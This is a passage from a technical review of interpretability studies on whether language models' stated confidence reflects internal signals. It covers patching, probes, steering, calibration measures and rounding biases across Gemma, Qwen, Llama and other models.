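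For the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions. This left the question intact but erased the answer. On 200 questions where Gemma had been confident, its stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored one original activation at a time and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{clean}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

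Restoring the newline activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the drop in average confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered −1.4%. If the average had fallen from 85% to 5%, for example, restoring the newline would have brought it back to about 24%. Restoring the reporting position in the late layers recovered nearly all of the drop, as expected, because the model computes its output directly from that activation.

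To test whether Gemma's stated confidence depends on the activation at the newline, the researchers replaced that activation with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This ablation partly disrupted the stated confidence, most of all at layer 25. Ablating the next token had no effect.

The newline activation seems to carry more than an answer from which later layers work out a confidence. The results above don't establish this, so the researchers tested it by swapping newline activations between questions of similar length. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those from swaps between two questions with the same level of confidence. If the activation had carried only the answer, any swap would have paired the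 question with another question's answer, and the confidence level of that other question should have made no difference.

### Following the information through attention

Information moves from one position to another only through attention, so the researchers could block a route between two positions by setting the attention weights between them to zero. They then counted how often the stated confidence changed. They did this with the ten-phrase prompt and with a much shorter one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 almost directly after the answer. The table gives the approximate share of stated confidences that changed.

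| Attention blocked | Ten-phrase prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From the reporting position to the token after the newline (control) | 10% | 10% |
| From the reporting position to the question and answer | 10% | 10% |
| From the reporting position to the newline | no effect | 21% |
| From the newline to the answer | not reported | 20% |
| From all later positions to the newline | 20% | not reported |
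| From all later positions to the answer | 70% | not reported |
| The same, except that the newline keeps its access | 40% | not reported |

Blocking the reporting position's direct access to the question and answer changed no more reports than the control did, which is strong evidence that Gemma doesn't compute its confidence from scratch at that position. With the short prompt, blocking the newline's access to the answer had the most effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the reporting position's access to the newline had the most effect at layers 30 to 36. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the reporting position.

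The 21% is only about 11 points above the control, so blocking the direct link left most reports unaffected. With the ten-phrase prompt, the same block had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the instruction tokens pass the information along in that case, giving it many routes to the reporting position.

This explanation weakens their claim to have ruled out just-in-time computation. The instruction tokens come after the request has begun and can also attend to the answer, so part of the evaluation could take place there on request. In the bottom two rows of the table, cutting off every later position from the answer changed 70% of reports, and letting only the newline keep its access reduced this to 40%. So the newline provides much of the information, but a good deal seems to travel by other routes. The researchers conclude that cached retrieval is the dominant mechanism but not the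 only one. The figures clearly support a substantial role for cached retrieval, but it is harder to say whether it dominates.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that blocking attention in some layers does not remove any information that moved in earlier layers. The positive results are therefore more reliable than the null ones.

### More than token probability

To find out what the newline signal contains, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence on 3,000 questions from the token probabilities of its answers. They used six measures based on the logarithms of these probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The researchers then added the newline activations to the regression and computed

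$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token measures}}$$

At layer 40, the newline activations explained a further 38 percentage points. Most of the information they contain about the stated confidence is therefore either absent from the token probabilities or present in a form that these six measures don't capture.

In the study, Gemma stated its confidence in the same answers under two prompts, one with the confidence instructions first and one with them last. The two sets of reports correlated at 0.63, so one explained about 40% of the variance in the other. The 10% for token probability looks less negligible when compared with this 40% than with 100%. The 38 points come from layer 40, but interventions at the newline worked best around layer 25, and the short-prompt experiment suggests that the reporting position retrieves the signal at layers 30 to 36. Some of the information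 at layer 40 may therefore arrive too late to affect the report.

A further experiment targeted the position that starts the answer. This is the colon just before the answer, whose final activation determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of the state that generates the answer, interventions at this colon should change it. Steering, patching and ablation there all had no effect. Probes could still recover some information about the stated confidence, explaining about 20% of the variance, compared with about 75% at the newline in the same analysis. (That analysis tuned the regression differently, which is presumably why its newline figure is higher than the one from the regression with token probabilities.)

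These results are evidence against a simple readout of token probability, but weaker evidence against other signals that arise while the model is choosing its answer. The model chooses only the answer's first token at the colon, and it chooses the rest at positions inside the answer. Steering at the last answer token did change the stated confidence, but this result is hard to interpret because that token is both part of the answer and a place where an evaluation could form. The six measures also cover only the tokens that Gemma wrote. They leave out the probability of rival answers, which a model could use to set its confidence.

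### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about people. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) sets out the main positions using a simple task in which a person judges whether something is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The person receives noisy internal evidence $X$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if $X$ is above zero.

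On a **first-order** account, the evidence that decides the answer also determines the confidence. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

which is never below 50%. A person with stronger evidence for "left" would have answered "left", so on this account nobody can give an answer and at the same time think it is probably wrong. But people often notice an error as soon as they have made it.

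A **postdecisional** account allows for this by adding evidence that arrives after the choice. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the evidence is 0.3. The person answers "right" with 65% confidence. If a second, independent sample of −1.0 then arrives, the total is −0.7, and the probability that "right" was correct drops to 20%.

On a **second-order** account, a person makes a choice using one signal and judges it using a different but correlated signal. They infer how reliable the choice was from the second signal and the choice itself, much as they might assess someone else's performance. If the two signals are identical, this reduces to the first-order account.

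Under the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of token probability. Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account, because the newline signal forms after the answer, token probability explains little of the stated confidence, and interventions at the colon before the answer have no effect.

All three findings fit the postdecisional account equally well. Processing after the answer could produce a signal at the newline that differs from token probability without requiring two distinct systems. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that human confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision, within the systems that made it. Fleming and Daw distinguish the second-order account by its prediction that the act of choosing itself provides evidence. People's confidence should therefore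 separate right from wrong answers better after choosing than before.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the confidence models state after answering is usually better calibrated, and predicts correctness better, than what they state beforehand. The gains are mostly modest and are largest in mathematics. But working through a mathematics problem produces new information about the answer, so a postdecisional account also predicts this improvement.

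For the question of tracking, it matters more that the simplest first-order account fails than which of these two accounts is correct. Under both, the stated confidence depends on an internal signal that token probability doesn't capture.

### A different signal but not a more accurate one

Kumaran and colleagues describe the newline signal as a "richer" evaluation of the answer. This might suggest that it gives a better idea of whether the answer is right, but Gemma's stated confidence doesn't bear this out. Its AUROC of 0.71 was below the 0.75 of mean token probability, though the two figures come from different samples. A follow-up study by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compares the two on the same 7,227 questions:

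| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since the two measures correlate only weakly (0.23 to 0.29 in the original study), each probably contains some information about correctness that the other lacks. A signal can also explain much of the variance in stated confidence but have little to do with correctness, if it reflects how convincing an answer seems to the model. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used a two-stage abstention task to test what reported confidence measures and reached the conclusion in the title.

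The stated confidence may also change between the newline and the output. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to components that act at the final position, mostly in the middle to late layers.

### Other prompts and models

The main pattern held when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase, and when it answered questions from BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, swapping in activations from high-confidence questions raised the stated confidence on low-confidence ones more than the reverse swap lowered it on high-confidence ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma was highly confident on most questions. They also found the pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model about a quarter of Gemma's size, although steering had less effect there. They did not test paraphrases of the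 prompts or instructions to sound confident or uncertain.

The main experiments did not allow reasoning, which made the path easier to trace but less typical of how models are now used. The researchers repeated several of them on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that writes out its reasoning before answering. They showed Magistral its full reasoning and answer, then asked it to state its confidence without reasoning further. Patching the newline activation restored much of the confidence, and swapping activations shifted it, mainly upwards.

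But ablating the newline activation in Magistral changed the stated confidence no more than the control did. Probes showed that information about the stated confidence built up during the reasoning, and that the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline did. Magistral could presumably still draw on the reasoning without the newline signal. So in a model that reasons, the newline activation can be enough to restore confidence without being necessary for it.

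### Error detection

A signal that evaluates the answer should affect more than the stated confidence. In the follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to judge each of its own answers correct ("Y") or incorrect ("N"). It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject, while the confidence Gemma had stated in an earlier run predicted this with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis. So stated confidence and the verdict share something that token probability lacks, which resembles the abstention result.

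A probe on the newline activations at layer 30 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, even though the newline comes before the request to verify. The best combination of token probability, stated confidence and actual correctness reached 0.908, and a classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.564. The researchers infer that the activations contain more information about Gemma's accuracy than its stated confidence does.

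The probe's score of 0.986 measures how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right. Gemma's verdicts missed two thirds of its own errors, so a probe that reproduces those verdicts will miss most of the errors too. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with correctness.

The researchers also treat error detection as evidence for the second-order account. They argue that a first-order system can't judge its own answer wrong, because it always gives the answer it considers most probable. This argument holds for a choice between left and right, where the most probable option has a probability of at least 50%. But in an open trivia question, the most probable answer might have a probability of only 20%, and a first-order system could correctly judge that answer to be probably wrong. Token probability fails to predict the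 verdict on wrong answers, which is better evidence because it suggests that the verdict depends on something else.

A test with other people's mistakes helps to rule out the possibility that Gemma judges only how hard the question looks, in which case its confidence wouldn't depend on the answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answer to each of 1,929 questions and presented them as a candidate's answers:

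| Wrong answer | Gemma's average confidence | Share that Gemma accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.31 | 31% |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 0.12 | 11% |
| Unrelated | 0.06 | 2% |

The questions were the same each time, so the differences must come from the answers. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, which suggests that its own errors are especially hard for it to detect.

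The researchers again erased the answer and restored single activations, this time to test whether the newline signal affects the verdict. They measured the result with $d'$, which compares how often Gemma confirms right and wrong answers and is zero when it confirms both equally often. Erasing the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, which recovered about 74% of the loss, much more than for stated confidence. But ablating the newline alone had no effect on $d'$. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token reduced it to 0.82, and ablating both reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to carry overlapping information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

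The researchers then asked Gemma for a second answer, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. They suggest that the newline signal also indicates which errors Gemma has the knowledge to correct. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a newline probe weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while stated confidence, token probability and the strength of the verdict combined did no better than chance. The accuracy gain may also have come from reasoning, which the second answers often contained but the prompt for the first answers had forbidden.

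Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. The newline probes also worked for Gemma on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But probes trained on one task did not always work on the other. A verdict probe trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, while one trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI. Gemma has a usable evaluation signal at the newline in both tasks, but the signal only partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, that one decoding method should work across subjects.

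## Where internal signals and stated confidence disagree

Gemma's stated confidence depends on a signal that forms after the model answers, but is slightly worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Other researchers claim that a model's activations contain a much better estimate of its accuracy than its stated confidence does. If so, stated confidence could track one internal signal while leaving out a more useful one.

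### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar make the most detailed case that internal signals and stated confidence can disagree in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, testing both the base version of each model, which is trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version. The questions came from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

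The study used three prompts. The correctness prompt asked only for a solution. The confidence prompt asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and told the model not to solve it. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and then the solution.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and took the share of right answers. They trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the last token of the correctness prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe was a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights). In the base version of Qwen, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy was 0.80. On held-out questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and similar probes on the confidence prompt explained up to 85% of the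 variance in stated confidence.

The weight vectors of the two probes, $w$ and $v$, pointed in unrelated directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w,v) = \frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy and fails to read it out when it states a confidence.

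The 85% is less surprising because the probe may only be detecting the model's choice of digits. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the probe reads the position where the model is about to write the number.

Miao and Ungar also compared contrastive directions for confidence and accuracy. The confidence direction is the average activation in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases, and the accuracy direction is calculated in the same way. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 under the confidence prompt, but under the joint prompt it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well.

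The name doesn't fit the measurement, because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has reasoned in writing, and the joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution. The joint prompt also ends with formatting instructions for the answer, so its last token plays a different role from the colon in the confidence prompt. Either difference could change the cosine. A more direct test would check whether, under the joint prompt, the model states higher confidence on the questions it gets wrong more often.

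### What a cosine of zero shows

Perpendicular weight vectors don't imply unrelated signals. Suppose an activation has only two components, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.9. The accuracy probe uses only $x_1$, so its weights are $w = (1, 0)$, and the confidence probe uses only $x_2$, so its weights are $v = (0, 1)$. The cosine is 0. But the correlation between the two probes' outputs is

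$$\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma w)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}} = 0.9, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine leaves $\Sigma$ out. A model whose stated confidence followed $x_2$ would report its accuracy rather well, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

The cosine also depends on how researchers extract the directions. If the activations are normally distributed, a contrastive direction points along $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$. In the example, the two probe directions have a cosine of 0, but the contrastive directions are $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, which have a cosine of $1.8/1.81$, or 0.99. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a real case. It looks for directions that mark different kinds of failure on medical questions, and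 the cosines between pairs of these directions were 0.23 to 0.54 for probes and 0.79 to 0.86 for contrasts. The extraction method may partly explain why Miao and Ungar found +0.26 with contrasts and almost nothing with probes.

Miao and Ungar recognised the problem and added four analyses in an appendix. For each quantity, they found ten perpendicular directions that predicted it, then compared the two sets. The last column shows the result each analysis would give in the two-component example.

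| Analysis | Result | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets | 76° to 80° (about 79° for random sets) | 90° |
| Share of a probe's $R^2$ left after removing the other set | 96–99% for confidence, 72–96% for accuracy | 100% |
| Highest correlation between combinations from each set | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Variance in one quantity that the other's directions explain | at most 5.6% | 81% |

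The first two analyses have the same weakness as the cosine, because they would also show a clean separation in the example. The last two would have revealed the correlation, and they found little. So the appendix answers the objection. In these data, the signals that predict accuracy and those that predict stated confidence are nearly uncorrelated as well as nearly perpendicular.

This result makes the geometry less important, though. If the activations that predict accuracy barely predict stated confidence, then stated confidence probably had little to do with accuracy, and comparing the model's ratings with its results would show this. The geometry describes the poor self-report but doesn't explain it. The accuracy signal was also weaker in this analysis, where its directions explained only 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy beyond what the two sets shared.

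Kumaran and colleagues relied on a similar cosine in their study of error detection. They trained two probes on Gemma's activations after the answer, one to predict Gemma's verdict on the answer and the other to predict how often Gemma could retrieve the right answer in 20 attempts. The cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.007, and they infer from this that the two directions are independent. Their regression is better evidence. It used retrieval reliability, stated confidence, the verdict and token probability to predict whether Gemma would change its answer, with an AUROC of 0.919. Adding the verdict probe raised this to 0.958, so the probe contained information that the other measures lacked.

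Other experiments suggest that a direction predicting correctness can also be related to the uncertainty a model expresses. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fits such a direction to activations from the question alone. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" fell near the low end of this direction, lower than questions it tried and got wrong. The direction was trained with "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, which explains why these questions scored low but not why they scored lower than the other wrong answers.

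### Setting the stated number from a probe

Miao and Ungar produced the high- and low-confidence cases for their steering vector by adding notes to the confidence prompt. In one note, they told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should rate its confidence below 20 on most problems. In another, they told it that it was a capable problem solver and should not underestimate itself.

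The steering vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure. Because it comes from comparing cases within one question, it leaves out the part of confidence that should vary with difficulty. This makes it useful for changing the stated number but a poor way to study how the model assesses a question.

Steering with the vector changed the models' stated confidence. Mistral's average confidence on MATH was 65% without steering and ranged from 23% to 99% with different steering strengths. Qwen's average on TruthfulQA moved much less, from 53% to 64%. Vectors from MATH also worked on the other three datasets, and vectors from the base models worked on the instruction-tuned ones. The shifts are hard to compare in size because the unsteered averages differ between experiments. Llama's were 48% to 52% on three of the datasets in one experiment and 19% to 24% on the same three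 in another.

Miao and Ungar then used steering to correct the stated confidence. They first measured the average confidence $g(\alpha)$ that the model stated at each steering strength $\alpha$. For a new question $q$, the accuracy probe gave a target $\hat{c}_q$, and they chose the strength that would produce it on average:

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(\hat{c}_q)$$

If the probe gave 40%, for example, and a strength of −0.3 brought the average stated confidence to 40%, they steered at −0.3. They steered the model under the confidence prompt and had it solve the problems in a separate run, because steering lowered its accuracy when it solved a problem and stated its confidence in the same run. The table gives the calibration errors on MATH, in percentage points.

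| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar summarise the improvement in calibration as 4–7-fold, although the ratios in their results range from 3.4 to 10.6. The improvement is large either way, but the researchers produce it by reading the probe, working out the steering strength and pushing the stated confidence to the value they want. Showing the user the probe's output directly would achieve much the same calibration. The result confirms that the probe is informative and that the stated number is easy to move, but it doesn't show that the model itself could have used the probe's signal.

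### Forecasts that are mostly fixed before reasoning

In a forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues from the companies Goodfire and Eternis compare probes with stated confidence in models that reason before they answer. They mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to predict events from news articles. The prompt explained the Brier score and told the model to maximise its result. Even so, the model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, while its answers were right about 37% of the time.

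The researchers fitted probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out right, and did the same for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

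The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence in all three models. But in the forecaster, stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe did. The stated numbers were just too high. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the written reasoning contributes. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning block, so it had to answer immediately. Its average confidence on each question hardly changed. The rank correlation between its confidence with no reasoning and with full reasoning was 0.90 on the main test and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from another news source. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test's questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9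 percentage points. In the 8B model, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76.

A signal present before the model answers probably reflects mostly the question and the evidence. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt contained the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe could predict whether the model would be right by detecting whether the articles point to a clear candidate, and a careful reader of the same articles might predict this well too. By contrast, Gemma's confidence in trivia answers changed a lot when the researchers kept the question and swapped the answer.

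Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The equal AUROCs for their main model suggest a narrower conclusion, that the self-report distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the probe did but was on the wrong scale. Whether the model itself had the right scale depends on where the probe's calibration came from.

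### A fair comparison

The probe's advantage from being fitted to labels matters most when comparing calibration. If a researcher mislabelled half of the right answers as wrong and refitted the probe, the activations would be the same, but the probe would give much lower probabilities. The probe's scale comes from the labels, so a well-calibrated probe is not evidence that the model represents its success rate on that scale.

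A fairer comparison uses the probe's labels to correct the stated confidence too. A rising curve, fitted to those labels, converts each stated confidence to the success rate observed at that level, so that a forecaster's 93% becomes roughly 70%. Calibration is then compared on new questions. The correction doesn't change AUROC, because a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order. Miao and Ungar applied a similar correction to the probe's output but not to the unsteered confidence, so their 4–7-fold gain overstates the probe's advantage.

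In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) used token probabilities as the confidence of diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. On mathematics problems with swapped letters, rescaling cut one model's ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 but left its AUROC at 0.575. A probe on the activations raised the AUROC to 0.665. Because rescaling alone can lower ECE, an improvement in AUROC is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the confidence.

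Sarfati and colleagues made one comparison with recalibrated stated confidence, training Qwen3-8B with a method meant to improve its calibration and testing it on competition mathematics. The recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.929, with no other measure above 0.865. The probe was therefore better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its advantage in calibration disappeared once stated confidence was recalibrated.

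The GLM models also pass the AUROC test, with gaps of about 0.1. In some cases, the written reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which the probe could have detected. Without those cases, the gap for GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.110, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it fell to 0.055, and the interval included zero.

Even AUROC somewhat favours the probe, because learning which kinds of question a model tends to fail on changes how the probe ranks the answers as well as the scale of its scores. A stricter test would be to train a classifier on the words of the question and articles, combine it with stated confidence, and check whether adding the probe improves the predictions. Sarfati and colleagues ruled out reasoning length as an explanation for the GLM-4.5-Air result, but length is a much weaker baseline than the text.

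Comparisons between a probe and stated confidence also depend on what the probe detects. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model is working from corrupted input, even though the model's stated confidence only checks whether the output looks plausible. But a probe can detect corruption without detecting error. In the diffusion study, a probe told clean prompts from noisy ones almost perfectly but was close to chance at identifying wrong answers. A model that states high confidence on a corrupted prompt may therefore be failing to report the corruption while still reporting an estimate of its accuracy.

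### Agreement across thirty models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the model and the task. The study compared 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed options and two with free answers. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in one reply. The internal measure was the token probability of the chosen option, not a probe's output.

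The correlation between internal signals and stated confidence averaged only 0.135 across individual questions. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged the values within each combination of model, task and prompt. A model's stated confidence tends to be high on tasks where its internal signals indicate high confidence overall, but it is little help in deciding which individual answers to check.

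The average also hides large differences between tasks. For the base version of Qwen2.5-14B under one prompt, the correlation was 0.82 on a task about the meaning of word combinations, 0.62 on recognising paraphrases, 0.04 on reasoning about times and −0.09 on cause and effect. Agreement tended to be higher on easier tasks, but with only eight tasks the trend was not statistically reliable. A clear exception was choosing the funniest misspelling of a film or artist's name, which models did poorly. Their stated confidence still agreed well with their token probability, so the two measures can agree closely even when both are poor guides to correctness.

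The families differed too, with average correlations of 0.08 for Llama, 0.14 for Mistral and 0.18 for Qwen. The average fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in the newer Qwen3. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.17 compared with 0.12), but the difference could be due to chance. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

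For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. For an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, this measure correlated with stated confidence at 0.55 on TriviaQA, but at only 0.01 on questions about a passage in a conversation.

Stated confidence can track an internal signal even when the two correlate as weakly as this. Suppose the signal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model writes 9 when it is below 0.01 and 10 otherwise. The signal completely determines the stated score, but their correlation is only 0.17. Many of the models did give mostly a few high scores. In the 14B base models, the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3, where the correlation was also weaker. In a regression over 363 results that controlled for model family, size and task, a wider spread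 of stated scores went with a higher correlation.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that turns many different internal states into the same number. The description fits the data, but the study didn't intervene on any model, so it can't show that the number comes from the internal signal at all.

### Two signals or different experiments

Kumaran and colleagues found that an internal signal drives Gemma's stated confidence, while the probe studies found that activations often predict accuracy better than stated confidence does. These results are compatible because the stated number may depend on one signal, such as how convincing an answer seems to the model, while another signal in the same activations better predicts whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar's results show this pattern in a single study. Steering along the confidence direction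 changed the stated number, while a direction nearly unrelated to it predicted accuracy.

The forecasting study contains some evidence that the signals are less separate than this. In 1,792 cases, the researchers removed one article from the prompt or added a false one, then measured how much the stated probability and the output of a correctness probe changed. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the changes were in the same direction 84% of the time. This is weaker evidence than steering, because a change to the prompt can affect both separately, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's stated probabilities do not depend on its internal estimate.

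The studies also differ in ways that could explain the conflict without two signals.

| | Miao and Ungar | Sarfati and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7–8B, mainly base versions | 8B and 32B forecasters, two GLM models | mainly Gemma 3 27B |
| When the model states its confidence | before solving | after reasoning and answering | after a finished answer, without reasoning |
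| Where researchers read the activations | end of the prompt | mostly across the reasoning | line break after the answer |
| What the accuracy probe predicts | share of 50 attempts that are right | whether this forecast is right | whether this answer is right |

Timing is probably the most important difference. Miao and Ungar's models rated problems they had not tried to solve, so they had no answer to evaluate. The cached signal in Gemma forms only once there is an answer. A model might therefore be poor at reporting its general chance of solving a problem but much better at reporting how likely a particular answer is to be correct.

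Model size is a less likely explanation. Miao and Ungar warn that their findings may not hold in larger models, but Kumaran and colleagues found the same caching pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is the same size and generation as one of Miao and Ungar's models. However, steering had less effect in Qwen than in Gemma. Post-training could matter more, since most of Miao and Ungar's analysis concerns base models, which haven't been trained to follow requests to rate themselves.

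None of these studies steered a model along its accuracy direction to see whether the stated confidence changed. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe only to choose a target and always steered along the confidence direction. To test this, researchers could fit both directions in one model after it finishes an answer, then steer along each. If only the confidence direction changed the stated number, the model would have an indicator of its accuracy that it doesn't use when stating its confidence. If both directions changed the number, the model would be using the accuracy signal, and the remaining error would lie in how it converts that signal into a number.

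## Why the stated number is too high and depends on the prompt

A model that uses an accurate internal signal can still state the wrong confidence, because it can make errors when it turns the signal into a number or a phrase. Some errors push all the numbers up, and a user with enough answers marked right or wrong can correct for that. Other errors give the same number to answers with different chances of being right, and adjusting the number afterwards cannot separate those answers.

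### Rounding and clustering

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems. The three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the replies, though they are only about a fifth of the scale.

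| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

Dai and Wang infer that models write their most common confidence value by default, based on the gap between that value and the models' accuracy. But a model that reported its internal signal on an inflated scale would show the same gap. The few values the models use still carry information, since the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

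The exact figures need replicating. In all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence value drops by exactly four points from MMLU to the mathematics problems and by another four from the mathematics problems to TruthfulQA, which would be a surprising coincidence in real measurements. Other studies also support the finding that stated confidence clusters. Ghosh and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models, which stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

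The preference for round numbers is strong enough to persist on unusual scales. A model that correctly converted a probability of 0.8 would write 31 on a scale from 3 to 38, and 92 on a scale from 60 to 100. On the first scale, multiples of five are 7 of the 36 values, yet they made up 58% to 68% of replies, and up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the range. On the second, replies clustered near the top. Dai and Wang attribute the preference to the frequency of round numbers in training text. This is plausible, and they found the same preference in two models' probabilities for the number tokens, but they didn't test the explanation by varying the training text.

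A coarser scale, from 0 to 20, seemed to work better than the usual 0 to 100. The researchers compared scales using the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency from psychology. It divides the information about correctness in a person's confidence (meta-$d'$) by the information behind their answers ($d'$), so 1 means the confidence reflects all of that information and 0 means it reflects none. Averaged over seven models, the M-ratio was 0.82 on the 0 to 20 scale, 0.76 on 0 to 100 and 0.70 on 0 to 5.

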